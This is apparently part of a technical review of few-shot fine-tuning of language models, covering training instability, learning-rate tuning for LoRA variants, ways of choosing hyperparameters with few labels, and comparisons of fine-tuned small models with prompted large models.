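The usual recipe looks more stable than Mixout on RTE only because so many of its runs failed in the same way. The usual recipe's mean on RTE is below the majority-class baseline. The recommended recipe improved the mean on every task, although its best run on RTE scored lower than Mixout's (71.1 against 74.4).

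Longer training did not cause overfitting in these experiments. Across 450 models trained on RTE with various settings, accuracy on unseen examples didn't decline even when the training loss fell to 0.00001. However, models with the same near-zero training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy. The few-shot failures in *MEAL* are similar. Both good and bad runs had fitted all 32 training examples, so a recipe that lowers the training loss can't help with those failures.

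The recommended number of epochs also gives fewer updates on a smaller dataset. Twenty epochs on RTE's full training set are about 3,100 updates. Mosbach and colleagues cite this advice for their OPT experiments and doubled the number of epochs, but with 16 examples that came to only 40 updates. The advice to train until the training loss is almost zero transfers more easily because it doesn't depend on dataset size.

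### Longer training and reset layers

*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Without bias correction in Adam, 48% of its 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%. PyTorch's Adam, which the paper used for the corrected runs, includes the correction, so this fault is mainly a reason to distrust older results.

They also tried resetting some of BERT's top layers to random values before fine-tuning, on the theory that these layers are too specialised for the pretraining task. In another experiment, they trained on 1,000 examples for 200 to 3,200 updates instead of the 96 that three epochs take at batch size 32. The table gives test scores and standard deviations over 20 seeds.

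| Dataset, 1,000 examples | 3 epochs | Longer | 3 epochs, layers reset | Longer, layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 52.2 (4.2) | 67.5 (1.1) | 66.4 (0.6) | 68.8 (0.5) |
| QNLI | 78.6 (2.0) | 81.4 (0.9) | 81.9 (0.5) | 82.1 (0.3) |
| QQP | 74.0 (2.7) | 77.4 (0.8) | 77.2 (0.7) | 77.6 (0.6) |
| SST-2 | 89.7 (1.5) | 90.9 (0.5) | 90.8 (0.4) | 91.2 (0.5) |

On MNLI, longer training alone added 15 points, more than many papers report for a new method. Training longer or resetting layers each gave most of the available improvement, and combining them added little. But resetting layers is unlikely to suit pattern-based fine-tuning, because the method relies on the top layers to predict the label words.

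The best number of updates differed between tasks, and Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning it for each dataset. They tuned it using 1,000 further labelled examples for each of the four datasets in the table. Longer training didn't always help, and it slightly lowered the average with the full training sets of MRPC and CoLA.

When Zhang and colleagues retested earlier remedies with the corrected optimiser, most of the reported benefits shrank. For instance, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, similar to the one that improved HANS results for RoBERTa, did not noticeably change in-domain scores. Some of these methods had apparently compensated for a fault in the baseline.

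### Tuned learning rates and LoRA variants

The same thing seems to have happened with LoRA. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants, often reporting large gains over the original. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how 64 papers on such methods had tuned the plain LoRA baseline. It classed 46 of them as using a fixed learning rate, though a few of these did try a second value. The audit counted the learning rate or batch size as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values, and it ignored tuning on models such as RoBERTa. By this standard, only one paper tuned both and also compared different ranks.

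Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. Some variants differ from plain LoRA only in the starting values of the two added matrices. PiSSA, for example, takes these values from the largest components of the pretrained weights instead of using random values and zeros. On Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 100,000 mathematical problems, all ten methods came within 0.84 points of each other when each used its best learning rate. But PiSSA's best rate was a tenth of plain LoRA's, and the best rates for OLoRA and LoRA-GA were 18.2 times lower than plain LoRA's. In smaller comparisons of five methods on Gemma and Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, the largest gap they report was 2.15 points, for Gemma-3-1B on writing code with a LoRA rank of 4.

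Their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics show how a fixed rate can mislead. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA, batch 16 | PiSSA, batch 16 | LoRA, batch 128 | PiSSA, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.00011 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.00036 | 19.9 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 20.3 | 16.9 |
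| Best of 12 rates | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

At the lowest learning rate shown, PiSSA is nearly 5 points ahead of LoRA at both batch sizes, but at the highest, LoRA is more than 3 points ahead. A comparison at only one of these rates could therefore show a clear win for either method.

In the table, batch size also appears to matter little if the learning rate is tuned to match. Lee and colleagues describe the best learning rate as proportional to the batch size, but with a batch eight times as large, it rose only 5.6-fold for LoRA and 3.2-fold for PiSSA. The number of epochs was fixed, so larger batches meant fewer updates, and part of the increase may just compensate for that. At batch sizes of 256 and above, the best achievable accuracy of both methods began to fall.

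### Curvature or small gradients?

Lee and colleagues explain the different best rates by the curvature of the loss. Along one direction near a minimum, the loss is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so one step of plain gradient descent gives

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$$

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step. With a rate above 2/λ, each step ends further from the minimum than it began. In a model with many weights, the direction with the highest curvature sets this limit. Its curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If that eigenvalue is ten times as large, the learning rate should be about a tenth as large.

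They measured it at the start of training for the variants that change LoRA's starting values:

| Method | Curvature relative to LoRA | Best rate, times lower than LoRA's |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | About 2 | 1.8 |
| MiLoRA | About 2 | 3.2 |
| PiSSA | About 10 | 10 |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | Up to 100 | 18.2 |

The order is right, and the match for PiSSA is close. But for OLoRA and LoRA-GA, the rate predicted from curvature is much lower than the one that worked best. The formula is also for plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales every gradient, and the curvature may change during training. The measurements therefore support using curvature as a rough guide to where to search, but not to calculate the best rate.

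*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, January 2026) independently supports the main finding but explains it differently. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and 20 variants, also on 100,000 mathematical problems, at eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and plain LoRA 52.8%. At 0.0001, plain LoRA reached 75.5%, and the best score from any variant across all eight learning rates was only 0.08 points higher. The study used a single seed, so it can't reliably rank methods this close, but LoRA-GA's 11-point lead at the lowest rate, which disappears with tuning, is harder to attribute to chance.

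He and colleagues attribute the difference at low learning rates to plain LoRA's small gradients at the start of training. LoRA-GA's gradients are about 100 times larger, so it can learn at rates where LoRA barely moves. The two explanations are closely related. If the two added matrices were single numbers a and b, the change to a pretrained weight would be their product ab. The derivative of the loss L with respect to b would then be aL′, and the second derivative would be a²L″, where the primes denote derivatives with respect to the weight. A larger starting value of a therefore increases both the gradient and the curvature, so measuring either one can't show which is responsible.

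Small gradients alone are not a fully convincing explanation, because He and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. A more likely reason is that moving b by η changes the product by aη, so the same learning rate would make larger changes to the model if the starting values were larger.

Dropout, like learning rate, can distort a comparison. In He and colleagues' experiments, adding dropout to the LoRA layers made little difference to most methods but lowered LoRA-GA's accuracy from 72.0% to 51.3%.

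### Do the best settings carry over to a few dozen labels?

Lee et al. and He et al. both used far more than 32 labelled examples. Lee et al. used between 15,000 and 104,000 training examples in their main sweeps, and as few as 5,000 in an additional test. He et al. used 100,000 for their language-generation sweeps and also tuned the learning rate for RoBERTa-base on the GLUE tasks, some of which have only a few thousand examples.

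The gap is smaller when measured in updates. One pass through 5,000 examples at batch size 64 takes 79 updates, about half as many as Mosbach and colleagues used for 128 examples. The tuned LoRA variants still performed alike in the 79-update test, so their similarity doesn't seem to require very long training. But a few-shot model sees the same examples dozens of times, and a learning rate that works for one pass over varied data may not suit 40 passes over 16 texts. He and colleagues also found that at a fixed learning rate, the methods differed more with fewer updates. Comparing methods without tuning the learning rate may therefore be especially misleading in few-shot learning.

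The order of methods by best learning rate may transfer between setups better than the rates themselves, which gives a user a place to start the search. LoRA-GA needed a learning rate less than a tenth of plain LoRA's in two setups with different training sets and LoRA ranks: Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics and Gemma-3-1B on commonsense questions.

In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used PET to fine-tune DeBERTa, a masked language model, on 32 or 64 labelled examples. In preliminary experiments, a fixed set of hyperparameters, as Schick and Schütze had used, gave worse results than settings chosen for each task. They then searched over the learning rate, maximum number of steps and pattern together, so the benefit of tuning can't be credited to the learning rate alone. Such a search also needs labelled examples for validation, which are scarce in few-shot learning.

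The BERT studies' advice to train longer at a lower learning rate only partly applies to few-shot fine-tuning. In *MEAL*, this made few-shot results more stable, as it had for BERT, but usually less accurate. Extra updates could help the failed BERT runs more, because those models hadn't yet learned their training examples.

Settings for full fine-tuning may not suit LoRA either. Mosbach and colleagues found that adding LoRA made little difference on RTE, but they list only one learning rate for their OPT experiments, 0.00001. If they also used that rate for LoRA, it was far below the 0.0002 to 0.001 that worked best for plain LoRA on Gemma-3-1B. A higher rate might then have improved few-shot LoRA, but the Gemma experiments used a different model, task and amount of data, so only a sweep on the 16 examples could show whether it would.

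## Choosing settings when every label is needed for training

A hyperparameter sweep needs labelled examples to score each setting, and a user with 32 labels can't spare many of them from training. Researchers have tried using the same labels for training and scoring, borrowing settings from other datasets, and combining several settings instead of choosing one. Some of these methods produce good models, although none of them makes the scores from a small validation set precise.

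### How far a small validation set can mislead

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of p and its user measures that accuracy on n validation examples. The measurement has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p at 70% and 16 examples, the standard error is 11 points, so the user could easily measure anything from 50% to 90%.

Comparing settings and keeping the highest score adds an upward bias. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 16 examples. If their measurement errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will be 1.87 standard errors too high on average, so the best-scoring setting will appear to be about 91% accurate, 21 points above its true accuracy. (An exact binomial calculation, which allows for the ceiling at 100%, gives 20 points.) In practice, all the settings are scored on the same 16 examples, so their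 errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two settings' errors is 0.5, the bias falls to about 15 points.

The user in this example has lost nothing by choosing, since all the settings are equally good, but has badly misjudged the result. When the settings do differ, let τ be the standard deviation of their true accuracies. With independent normal errors, the chosen setting will beat a randomly picked one by an average of

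$$1.87 \, \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If τ is 3 points, this is 1.4 points, a quarter of the 5.6 that a perfect choice would gain. If τ is 10 points, it is 12 out of a possible 19. Sixteen examples can therefore help avoid terrible settings, but they are nearly useless for fine adjustments and might have helped more as training data. By the formula used earlier to count runs, detecting a 3-point difference between two settings would take about 3,700 validation examples, or half as many if the two settings' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

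Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in newer models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3, fine-tuned to answer mathematical or commonsense questions. In each of 75 runs, they picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

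They also used separate validation sets to choose checkpoints for 60 of the mathematical runs. Choosing by accuracy on about 310 examples instead of 32 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points, but the chosen checkpoint was still no better than the last one (a difference of 0.01 points, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last. These models wrote out their answers, so the figures may not apply to classifiers that compare label words. But keeping the last checkpoint needs no validation labels, which makes it a strong default.

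Choosing settings with too few validation examples can give a worse model than not fine-tuning at all. *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With 32 shots or fewer for validation, the usual procedure of fine-tuning with several settings and keeping the model with the best validation score gave a worse image classifier than the original CLIP. A more cautious rule, based also on how far each candidate's weights had moved from the original, gave a better classifier than the original CLIP.

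### Tuned and true few-shot learning

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that earlier work overestimated how well few-shot learning works because it didn't count the labels used for validation. They use the term "tuned few-shot learning" for training on a few examples but choosing settings on a large validation set. In their view, researchers should compare such a method with ordinary supervised training on all the labels, including those used for validation.

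One study tested ADAPET, a variant of PET whose settings had been tuned on full validation sets, with only 32 labels for both training and choosing settings. The study tried two standard ways of choosing among 16 combinations of checkpoint (after 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 updates) and share of input words hidden during training (four values from 7.5% to 15%).

Cross-validation divides the examples into K equal folds F₁ to F_K. For each fold, it trains a model on all the others and measures the loss L on the fold left out:

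$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\bigl(\text{model trained on all folds except } F_k;\; F_k\bigr)$$

With 32 labels and eight folds, each model trains on 28 examples and predicts four.

Minimum description length (MDL) trains only on the folds that come earlier in the sequence:

$$\text{MDL} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\bigl(\text{model trained on } F_1, \dots, F_{k-1};\; F_k\bigr)$$

Perez and colleagues put 16 examples in the first fold and two in each of the next eight. One model trained on 16 examples and predicted the next two, another trained on 18 and predicted the next two, and so on up to 30. The first fold has no earlier data to train on, so they gave every possible label equal probability there, which adds the same amount to every setting's score. The name comes from data compression. Storing a label takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.15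 bits if the probability was 0.9, so a method that learns quickly gives a short description of the labels.

After choosing a setting in one of these ways, they retrained on all 32 examples. The table gives their results on SuperGLUE, averaged over four draws of training examples.

| Choice of setting | BoolQ | COPA | RTE | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the 16 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
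| Average of the 16 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| MDL | 76.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 78.9 | 80.5 | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| Best of the 16 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 77.2 |

Neither method did better than picking a setting at random. On average, they scored about 4 points below the best setting, and Perez and colleagues put the loss at 2 to 10%, depending on the task.

The loss is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they identified the best setting on the same examples they used to report its score. CB has fewer than 60 of these examples, so some of the lead of the best of 16 settings will be due to luck. The comparison with the average setting doesn't have this bias, and it is also stronger evidence against cross-validation. Cross-validation scored 0.9 points below the average setting, but this gap is small compared with its standard deviation of 2.1 over four draws, so the experiment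 shows that choosing didn't help here, not that it did harm.

ADAPET scores 73.0, below the published validation scores of PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), although its own published score was 77.3. Perez and colleagues conclude that validation labels can create a false appearance of progress. But they didn't rerun PET and iPET under the same restrictions, so we can't tell which of the three is best.

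Both methods chose settings by loss, because accuracy on so few examples produces many ties. Using loss may have led to worse checkpoint choices, given what Chang and colleagues found about validation loss. Retraining also adds noise, since a setting that did well in eight runs can do badly in the ninth. Perez and colleagues suspect this noise is why even large numbers of labels helped so little. In a preliminary test, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 labels to choose a better-than-average setting on WiC and MultiRC, and on BoolQ 9,000 were still not enough.

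Most of the paper is about choosing prompts for GPT models whose weights stay fixed. On a test of factual recall with five examples in the prompt, choosing the prompt by cross-validation or MDL closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. These results aren't evidence about choosing a pattern for a model that will be fine-tuned.

### Repeated random splits

In FewNLU, Zheng and colleagues looked for a better way to divide the labels. With 64 labels and four splits, their procedure works as follows:

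1. Divide the 64 examples at random into 32 for training and 32 for validation. Do this four times.
2. For each setting, train a model on each of the four training sets and average the four validation scores.
3. Keep the setting with the highest average.
4. To evaluate a method, report the mean test score of the four models trained with that setting. To get a model for actual use, retrain on all 64 examples.

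The approach was tested with PET and DeBERTa on seven SuperGLUE tasks. The search covered two learning rates (0.000005 and 0.00001), two maximum training lengths (250 and 500 steps), two intervals between validation checks, and the available patterns. RTE has six patterns, so its search had 48 combinations.

They compared repeated random splits with other ways of dividing the same labelled examples. The table reports the rank correlation between validation and test scores across settings, which would be 1 if the validation scores put all the settings in the same order as the test scores.

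| Method | Examples per training set | Examples per validation set | Test score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random splits | 32 | 32 | 79.0 | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation, four folds | 48 | 16 | 78.7 | 0.44 |
| Bagging (training examples can repeat) | 32 | More than 32 | 77.6 | 0.67 |
| MDL | 32 to 56 | 8 | 77.0 | 0.37 |
| Random sets that can overlap | 32 | 32 | 76.9 | 0.61 |
| Two clusters of similar texts | Varies | Varies | 75.4 | 0.57 |

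Repeated splits beat cross-validation by 0.3 points in test score, which is negligible because the standard deviations on individual tasks were mostly between 1 and 5 points. The difference in correlation is much larger. On BoolQ, for example, the correlation was 0.71 with repeated splits and −0.05 with cross-validation. Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger validation sets.

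With 32 labels in total, cross-validation had a higher test score than repeated splits (74.6 against 73.6), though its correlation was still lower (0.31 against 0.57). The paper's claim that the number of labels doesn't affect the conclusion is therefore true only of the correlation. The test scores also depend on how much data each method trains on. Cross-validation uses three-quarters of the labels and repeated splits use half, so cross-validation can choose a worse setting and still produce a better model. Retraining on all the labels with each method's chosen setting would have separated the quality of the choice from the amount of training data.

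Validation worked much better here than for ADAPET, probably in part because the search included patterns, though there were also twice as many labels. On RTE, test scores varied with a standard deviation of 10.0 points when the pattern changed, and 0.7 when the learning rate changed. In a preliminary experiment with 64 labels on RTE, PET's usual settings gave 80.3% with the best pattern and 61.1% with the worst. Tuning the other settings separately for each pattern raised the average over patterns only from 67.4% to 70.4%. A small validation set can detect a spread of 10 points. The correlation of 0.72 may therefore come mostly from telling good patterns from bad ones, and the method could be much worse at picking a learning rate.

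The experiments also show that luck in the choice of checkpoint affects the validation score. When the validation frequency was varied on BoolQ, RTE and COPA, the standard deviation was 2.4 to 3.0 points for the validation score but only 0.5 to 1.2 points for the test score.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, the most extreme case, used 64 folds of one example each. It reached only 63.9% on RTE, and its validation scores correlated negatively with test scores on RTE (−0.51) and BoolQ (−0.80). Zheng and colleagues say that validating on a single example makes the choice close to random, but that alone wouldn't make the correlation negative. One possible reason is that an unstable model changes its answers often, so it is more likely to get the one validation example right at some checkpoint and receive a perfect score.

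### What changed when the methods were compared again

Zheng and colleagues then used repeated random splits to compare methods that had originally been evaluated in different ways. The models trained on 32 examples. The scores for PET with DeBERTa are identical to those in the 64-label experiment, so another 32 labels must have been used for validation. P-tuning learns the pattern as vectors, and FlipDA adds training examples that a language model generates from the labelled ones. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

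| Method | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 53.7 | 60.1 |
| PET | 70.7 | 79.0 |
| P-tuning | 71.8 | 79.5 |
| FlipDA | 72.6 | 80.4 |
| ADAPET | 74.4 | 79.0 |

With the stronger model, ADAPET's lead of almost 4 points over PET disappeared, and all four pattern-based methods scored within 1.4 points of each other. Standard fine-tuning scored at least 17 points lower than these methods with either model. The advantage of using a pattern held up much better under the stricter comparison than the claimed differences between pattern-based methods.

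Some methods fell from the top of the rankings to the bottom. On COPA with ALBERT, PET had the highest published score of the four methods, 95.0%, but fell to 81.8%, tied with ADAPET for last. FlipDA had the highest new score, 87.5%. On RTE, P-tuning fell from a published 76.5%, tied with ADAPET for first, to 63.3%, the lowest of the four. On WiC, three of the four scores rose. The new rankings are also uncertain, because the standard deviations on COPA were mostly 3 to 4 points and the four runs reused the same pool of labels.

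Zheng and colleagues also tried combining the methods with each other and with self-training on unlabelled text. The best combination for each task averaged 85.4, close to the 88.3 of a RoBERTa model trained on the full datasets. They chose the best from up to 50 combinations per task, apparently by test score, so the 85.4 is probably inflated somewhat by the selection bias that their procedure was meant to avoid.

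### Combining patterns instead of choosing one

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) replied to Perez's group that PET combines several patterns, so it doesn't need to find the best one. They wrote 23 patterns for each of AG's News, Yelp and Yahoo Questions and trained RoBERTa-base on 10 or 100 labels, with five training sets of each size. PET beat the best individual pattern on every dataset at both sizes.

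Part of this advantage came from PET's 1,000 unlabelled texts. Even with a single pattern, PET's final classifier did much better than the average model trained directly on the labels. Replacing the unlabelled texts with ones generated by GPT-2 changed accuracy by less than a point in almost every case, so real text wasn't essential.

A user doesn't need to write many patterns, since four did nearly as well as all 23. Accuracy also hardly changed when more than half of the patterns consisted of random tokens with random label words. The wording did matter for individual models. Patterns phrased as a question with a space for the answer did best on average, and those with only a blank did worst, whereas Logan and colleagues got fairly good results with such null patterns.

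Schick and Schütze used defaults for the remaining settings: a learning rate of 0.00001, 100 updates and a batch size of 4. They then varied these one at a time. The learning rate mattered most, and 0.00001 and 0.00005 gave the best results on all three datasets. A wide range of batch sizes and training lengths worked about equally well.

They also used two checks that need no validation labels. If a model got fewer than half of its training examples right, or gave every input the same label, they restarted it with another seed. These checks catch runs that never learned the task, but they would miss the few-shot failures in *MEAL*, where a bad run fitted all 32 training examples.

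### The RAFT benchmark

*RAFT* (2021) then introduced a benchmark of 11 practical tasks, such as spotting reports of adverse drug effects and sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Each task has 50 randomly chosen labelled examples and no validation set, and the test labels are secret, so nobody can use them for tuning. Users of a classification tool called Elicit had been willing to label roughly 50 examples.

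Schick and Schütze ran PET with ALBERT-xxlarge, question-and-answer patterns and mostly default settings. For tasks with two labels, they wrote two patterns and used each with two pairs of label words, yes/no and true/false. PET's average F1 was 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for crowd workers. PET came close to the crowd workers on seven of the 11 tasks but was far behind them at detecting hate speech in tweets (48.3 against 72.2). On one task, choosing papers for a systematic review, 49 of the 50 training examples had the same label, and both PET and the crowd workers did poorly.

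PET trained its final classifier on the unlabelled test texts. RAFT's rules allow this, but it means PET's lead over GPT-3 doesn't come only from better use of the 50 labels. Schick and Schütze also departed from the defaults when they found a problem in their checks, without using extra labels. For example, they doubled the training length for a task on terms of service because the models gave every training example the same label.

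*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that another fine-tuning method, T-Few, reached 75.8% on RAFT with the benchmark's standard prompts. It was the first system to exceed the crowd workers' score. PET was therefore not the only method to get good results without a validation set.

The RAFT results address only part of the objection from Perez and colleagues, who had claimed that a few labels can't identify good settings. Schick and Schütze used settings that had worked on other datasets rather than trying to identify good ones from a few labels. Perez and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of few-shot learning because it relies on labels from elsewhere. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since borrowed settings use none of the user's own labels. The two sets of results are also compatible, because an average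 setting for ADAPET did as well as a carefully chosen one.

Default settings may not suit a new model. For DeBERTa, Zheng and colleagues found settings that scored 3 points higher on RTE than PET's defaults, which were meant for ALBERT. Schick and Schütze also acknowledge that without validation, a user can't know how well the model will do on a new task.

Combining models instead of choosing one also works for learning rates, at least in image classification. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned an image model on one satellite photo per class. Across ten such training sets from the same dataset, the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40 and the best learning rate for the pretrained weights from 0.000002 to 0.00005, so no single default suited them all. Nine combinations of learning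 rates gave accuracies from 42.5% to 71.0%, with a mean of 60.0%. Averaging the predictions of all nine models gave 70.2%, close to the best combination, without any validation labels. On photos of aircraft, averaging the predictions beat every individual combination. Nobody seems to have run this test on pattern-based fine-tuning, but PET similarly combines models trained with different patterns.

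### Predicting each example before training on it

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, found a way to get validation scores without holding any labels back. They call it prequential selection, after a statistical approach that judges a model by its predictions of each next observation. For a given learning rate and number of epochs E, it works like this:

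1. Take the next labelled example and have the model predict its label.
2. Record whether the prediction was right, or how large the loss was.
3. Train on the example, taking E gradient steps.
4. Repeat until no examples are left, then average the recorded scores.

The user does this once for each setting and keeps the one with the best average. The model from that run has already trained on every example, so it is ready to use. With 30 examples and E = 10, one run makes 30 predictions and 300 updates. The scoring resembles that of MDL, but MDL as used for ADAPET required training eight separate models for each setting and then another from scratch.

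Every label now serves as a validation example, but with only 30 predictions, an average accuracy of 70% still has a standard error of 8 points. The early predictions also come from a model trained on almost no data, so the average favours settings that help the model learn quickly and is a poor estimate of the final model's accuracy.

Bornschein and colleagues used this procedure to compare fine-tuning, in-context learning and a combination of the two. In the combination, each training input begins with a few earlier examples and their answers, and the finished model also gets solved examples in its prompt. They tested Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The grid had three learning rates (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003) and five values of E (1, 2, 5, 10 and 15). The table gives average test accuracy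 over five seeds. Three tasks had fewer than 150 examples available in the larger condition.

| Training examples | Method | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | In-context learning | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| 150 | In-context learning | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| 150 | Both | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

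With 30 examples, in-context learning beat fine-tuning at every size. Increasing the number to 150 did not help in-context learning, but it improved fine-tuning by 10 to 23 points, which then came out ahead. The combination was clearly best throughout. The comparison slightly favours in-context learning, because its scores are for whichever number of prompt examples worked best.

Fine-tuning scored low partly because the model failed to answer in the right form. In one task, Hyperbaton, the model has to pick which of two sentences has its adjectives in the usual order. During training, the 2B model got 1.4% of its predictions right with fine-tuning alone and 85.2% with the combination. Guessing would give 50%, so the fine-tuned model can't have been giving one of the two permitted answers. A pattern-based classifier avoids this problem by comparing only the label words.

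The differences were smaller on 11 text-classification tasks with 50 to 100 examples each, which are closer to the tasks in the rest of this literature. For the three model sizes, fine-tuning averaged 77.7%, 81.2% and 82.6%, in-context learning averaged 74.9%, 82.1% and 82.5%, and the combination averaged 84.3%, 85.1% and 86.4%.

Bornschein and colleagues compared prequential selection with a single setting for all 23 tasks, which they chose by average test accuracy. The table gives the gain from prequential selection over that single setting, in points.

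| Method | Training examples | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Both | 30 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Both | 150 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the gains with 30 examples are uncertain, but the gains for fine-tuning with 150 are large. This result is more encouraging than the one for ADAPET, especially since the fixed setting benefited from test labels. The combination needed much less tuning, which may be as useful to someone with 30 labels as its higher accuracy.

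However, training on examples in sequence also hurts performance. With one fixed setting for all tasks, fine-tuning the 9B model on examples drawn freely from the whole set reached 53.2% with 30 examples and 68.1% with 150. The sequential version with a fixed setting reached 49.8% and 60.2%. Much of the gain from prequential selection in fine-tuning therefore only made up for the loss from training in sequence. Ordinary training with a good default setting did about as well as prequential selection, but Bornschein and colleagues needed test labels to find that default.

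They also repeated the Big-Bench Hard experiments on the 9B model with LoRA. Fine-tuning with 30 examples improved from 52.8% to 59.1%, while the other results changed by about a point or less. The improvement is well outside the margin of error, although they describe the effect of LoRA as minimal. The LoRA runs also used the Adam optimiser instead of Adafactor, so either change could be responsible.

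In further tests, the ranking of the methods depended on the task. In one, Gemma-2 27B had to track whether the number of ones in a 20-digit string was odd or even after each digit. In-context learning got barely 2% of strings right even with 300 examples, while fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples and the combination with about 30. In translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, both kinds of fine-tuning made the model slightly worse than in-context learning, perhaps because they disturbed skills it already had. The combination also worked with Qwen3 models on some Big-Bench Hard tasks. On judging whether statements about sports are plausible, where guessing would score about 50%, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 58%, compared with about 47% for in-context learning with a 30-billion-parameter model.

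Fine-tuning alone might have come closer to the combination if the grid had included longer training. Its best fixed setting at all three model sizes had E = 15, the longest training that Bornschein and colleagues tried.

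## Comparisons with prompted large models on applied tasks

In 2020, PET with 32 labels could match GPT-3, but the models available for prompting have since become far stronger. Someone who can describe a task to one of them may need no labels, so fine-tuning now has to be worth the cost of labelling and training. Most studies comparing the two approaches use hundreds or thousands of labels. They find that fine-tuning usually outperforms prompting given enough labels, but the number needed varies enormously between tasks.

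### How many labels a small model needs

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labelled examples small fine-tuned models need to match prompted large models on eight English datasets. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with a new classification layer on samples ranging from one example per class to the full dataset, and compared them with six prompted models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. They repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and most of the others 20 times, with new data splits, examples and seeds.

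They report two break-even points. The fine-tuned model reaches the first when its average score exceeds the prompted model's, and the second when its average minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation. For example, a fine-tuned model scoring 85 ± 3 has passed the first point against a prompted model scoring 82 ± 4, but not the second, because 85 − 3 is less than 82 + 4.

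The table compares the best model of each kind. "None" means that even the full dataset wasn't enough. SNIPS contains commands to a voice assistant, and DBPedia contains encyclopaedia entries.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels to beat instructions alone | With variance | Labels to beat in-context learning | With variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
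| CoLA | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | None |
| BoolQ | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | None |
| AG's News | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| TREC | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | None |
| DBPedia | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues conclude that small fine-tuned models need about 100 labels on average to beat prompted large models, and two to three times as many when variance is taken into account. Their table is less favourable to small models, with medians of 195 labels against instructions alone and about 340 against in-context learning. The number of classes matters a lot. On DBPedia, 40 labels, only about three per class, were enough to beat a prompt without examples.

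The second break-even point is a harsh test of fine-tuning when in-context learning is unstable. On SNIPS, the fine-tuned model was ahead on average from 50 labels but never reached the second point, even with all 15,000, because in-context learning did very well with some choices of prompt examples. Instability therefore counts in favour of prompting, although a user is just as likely to pick a bad set of examples as a good one.

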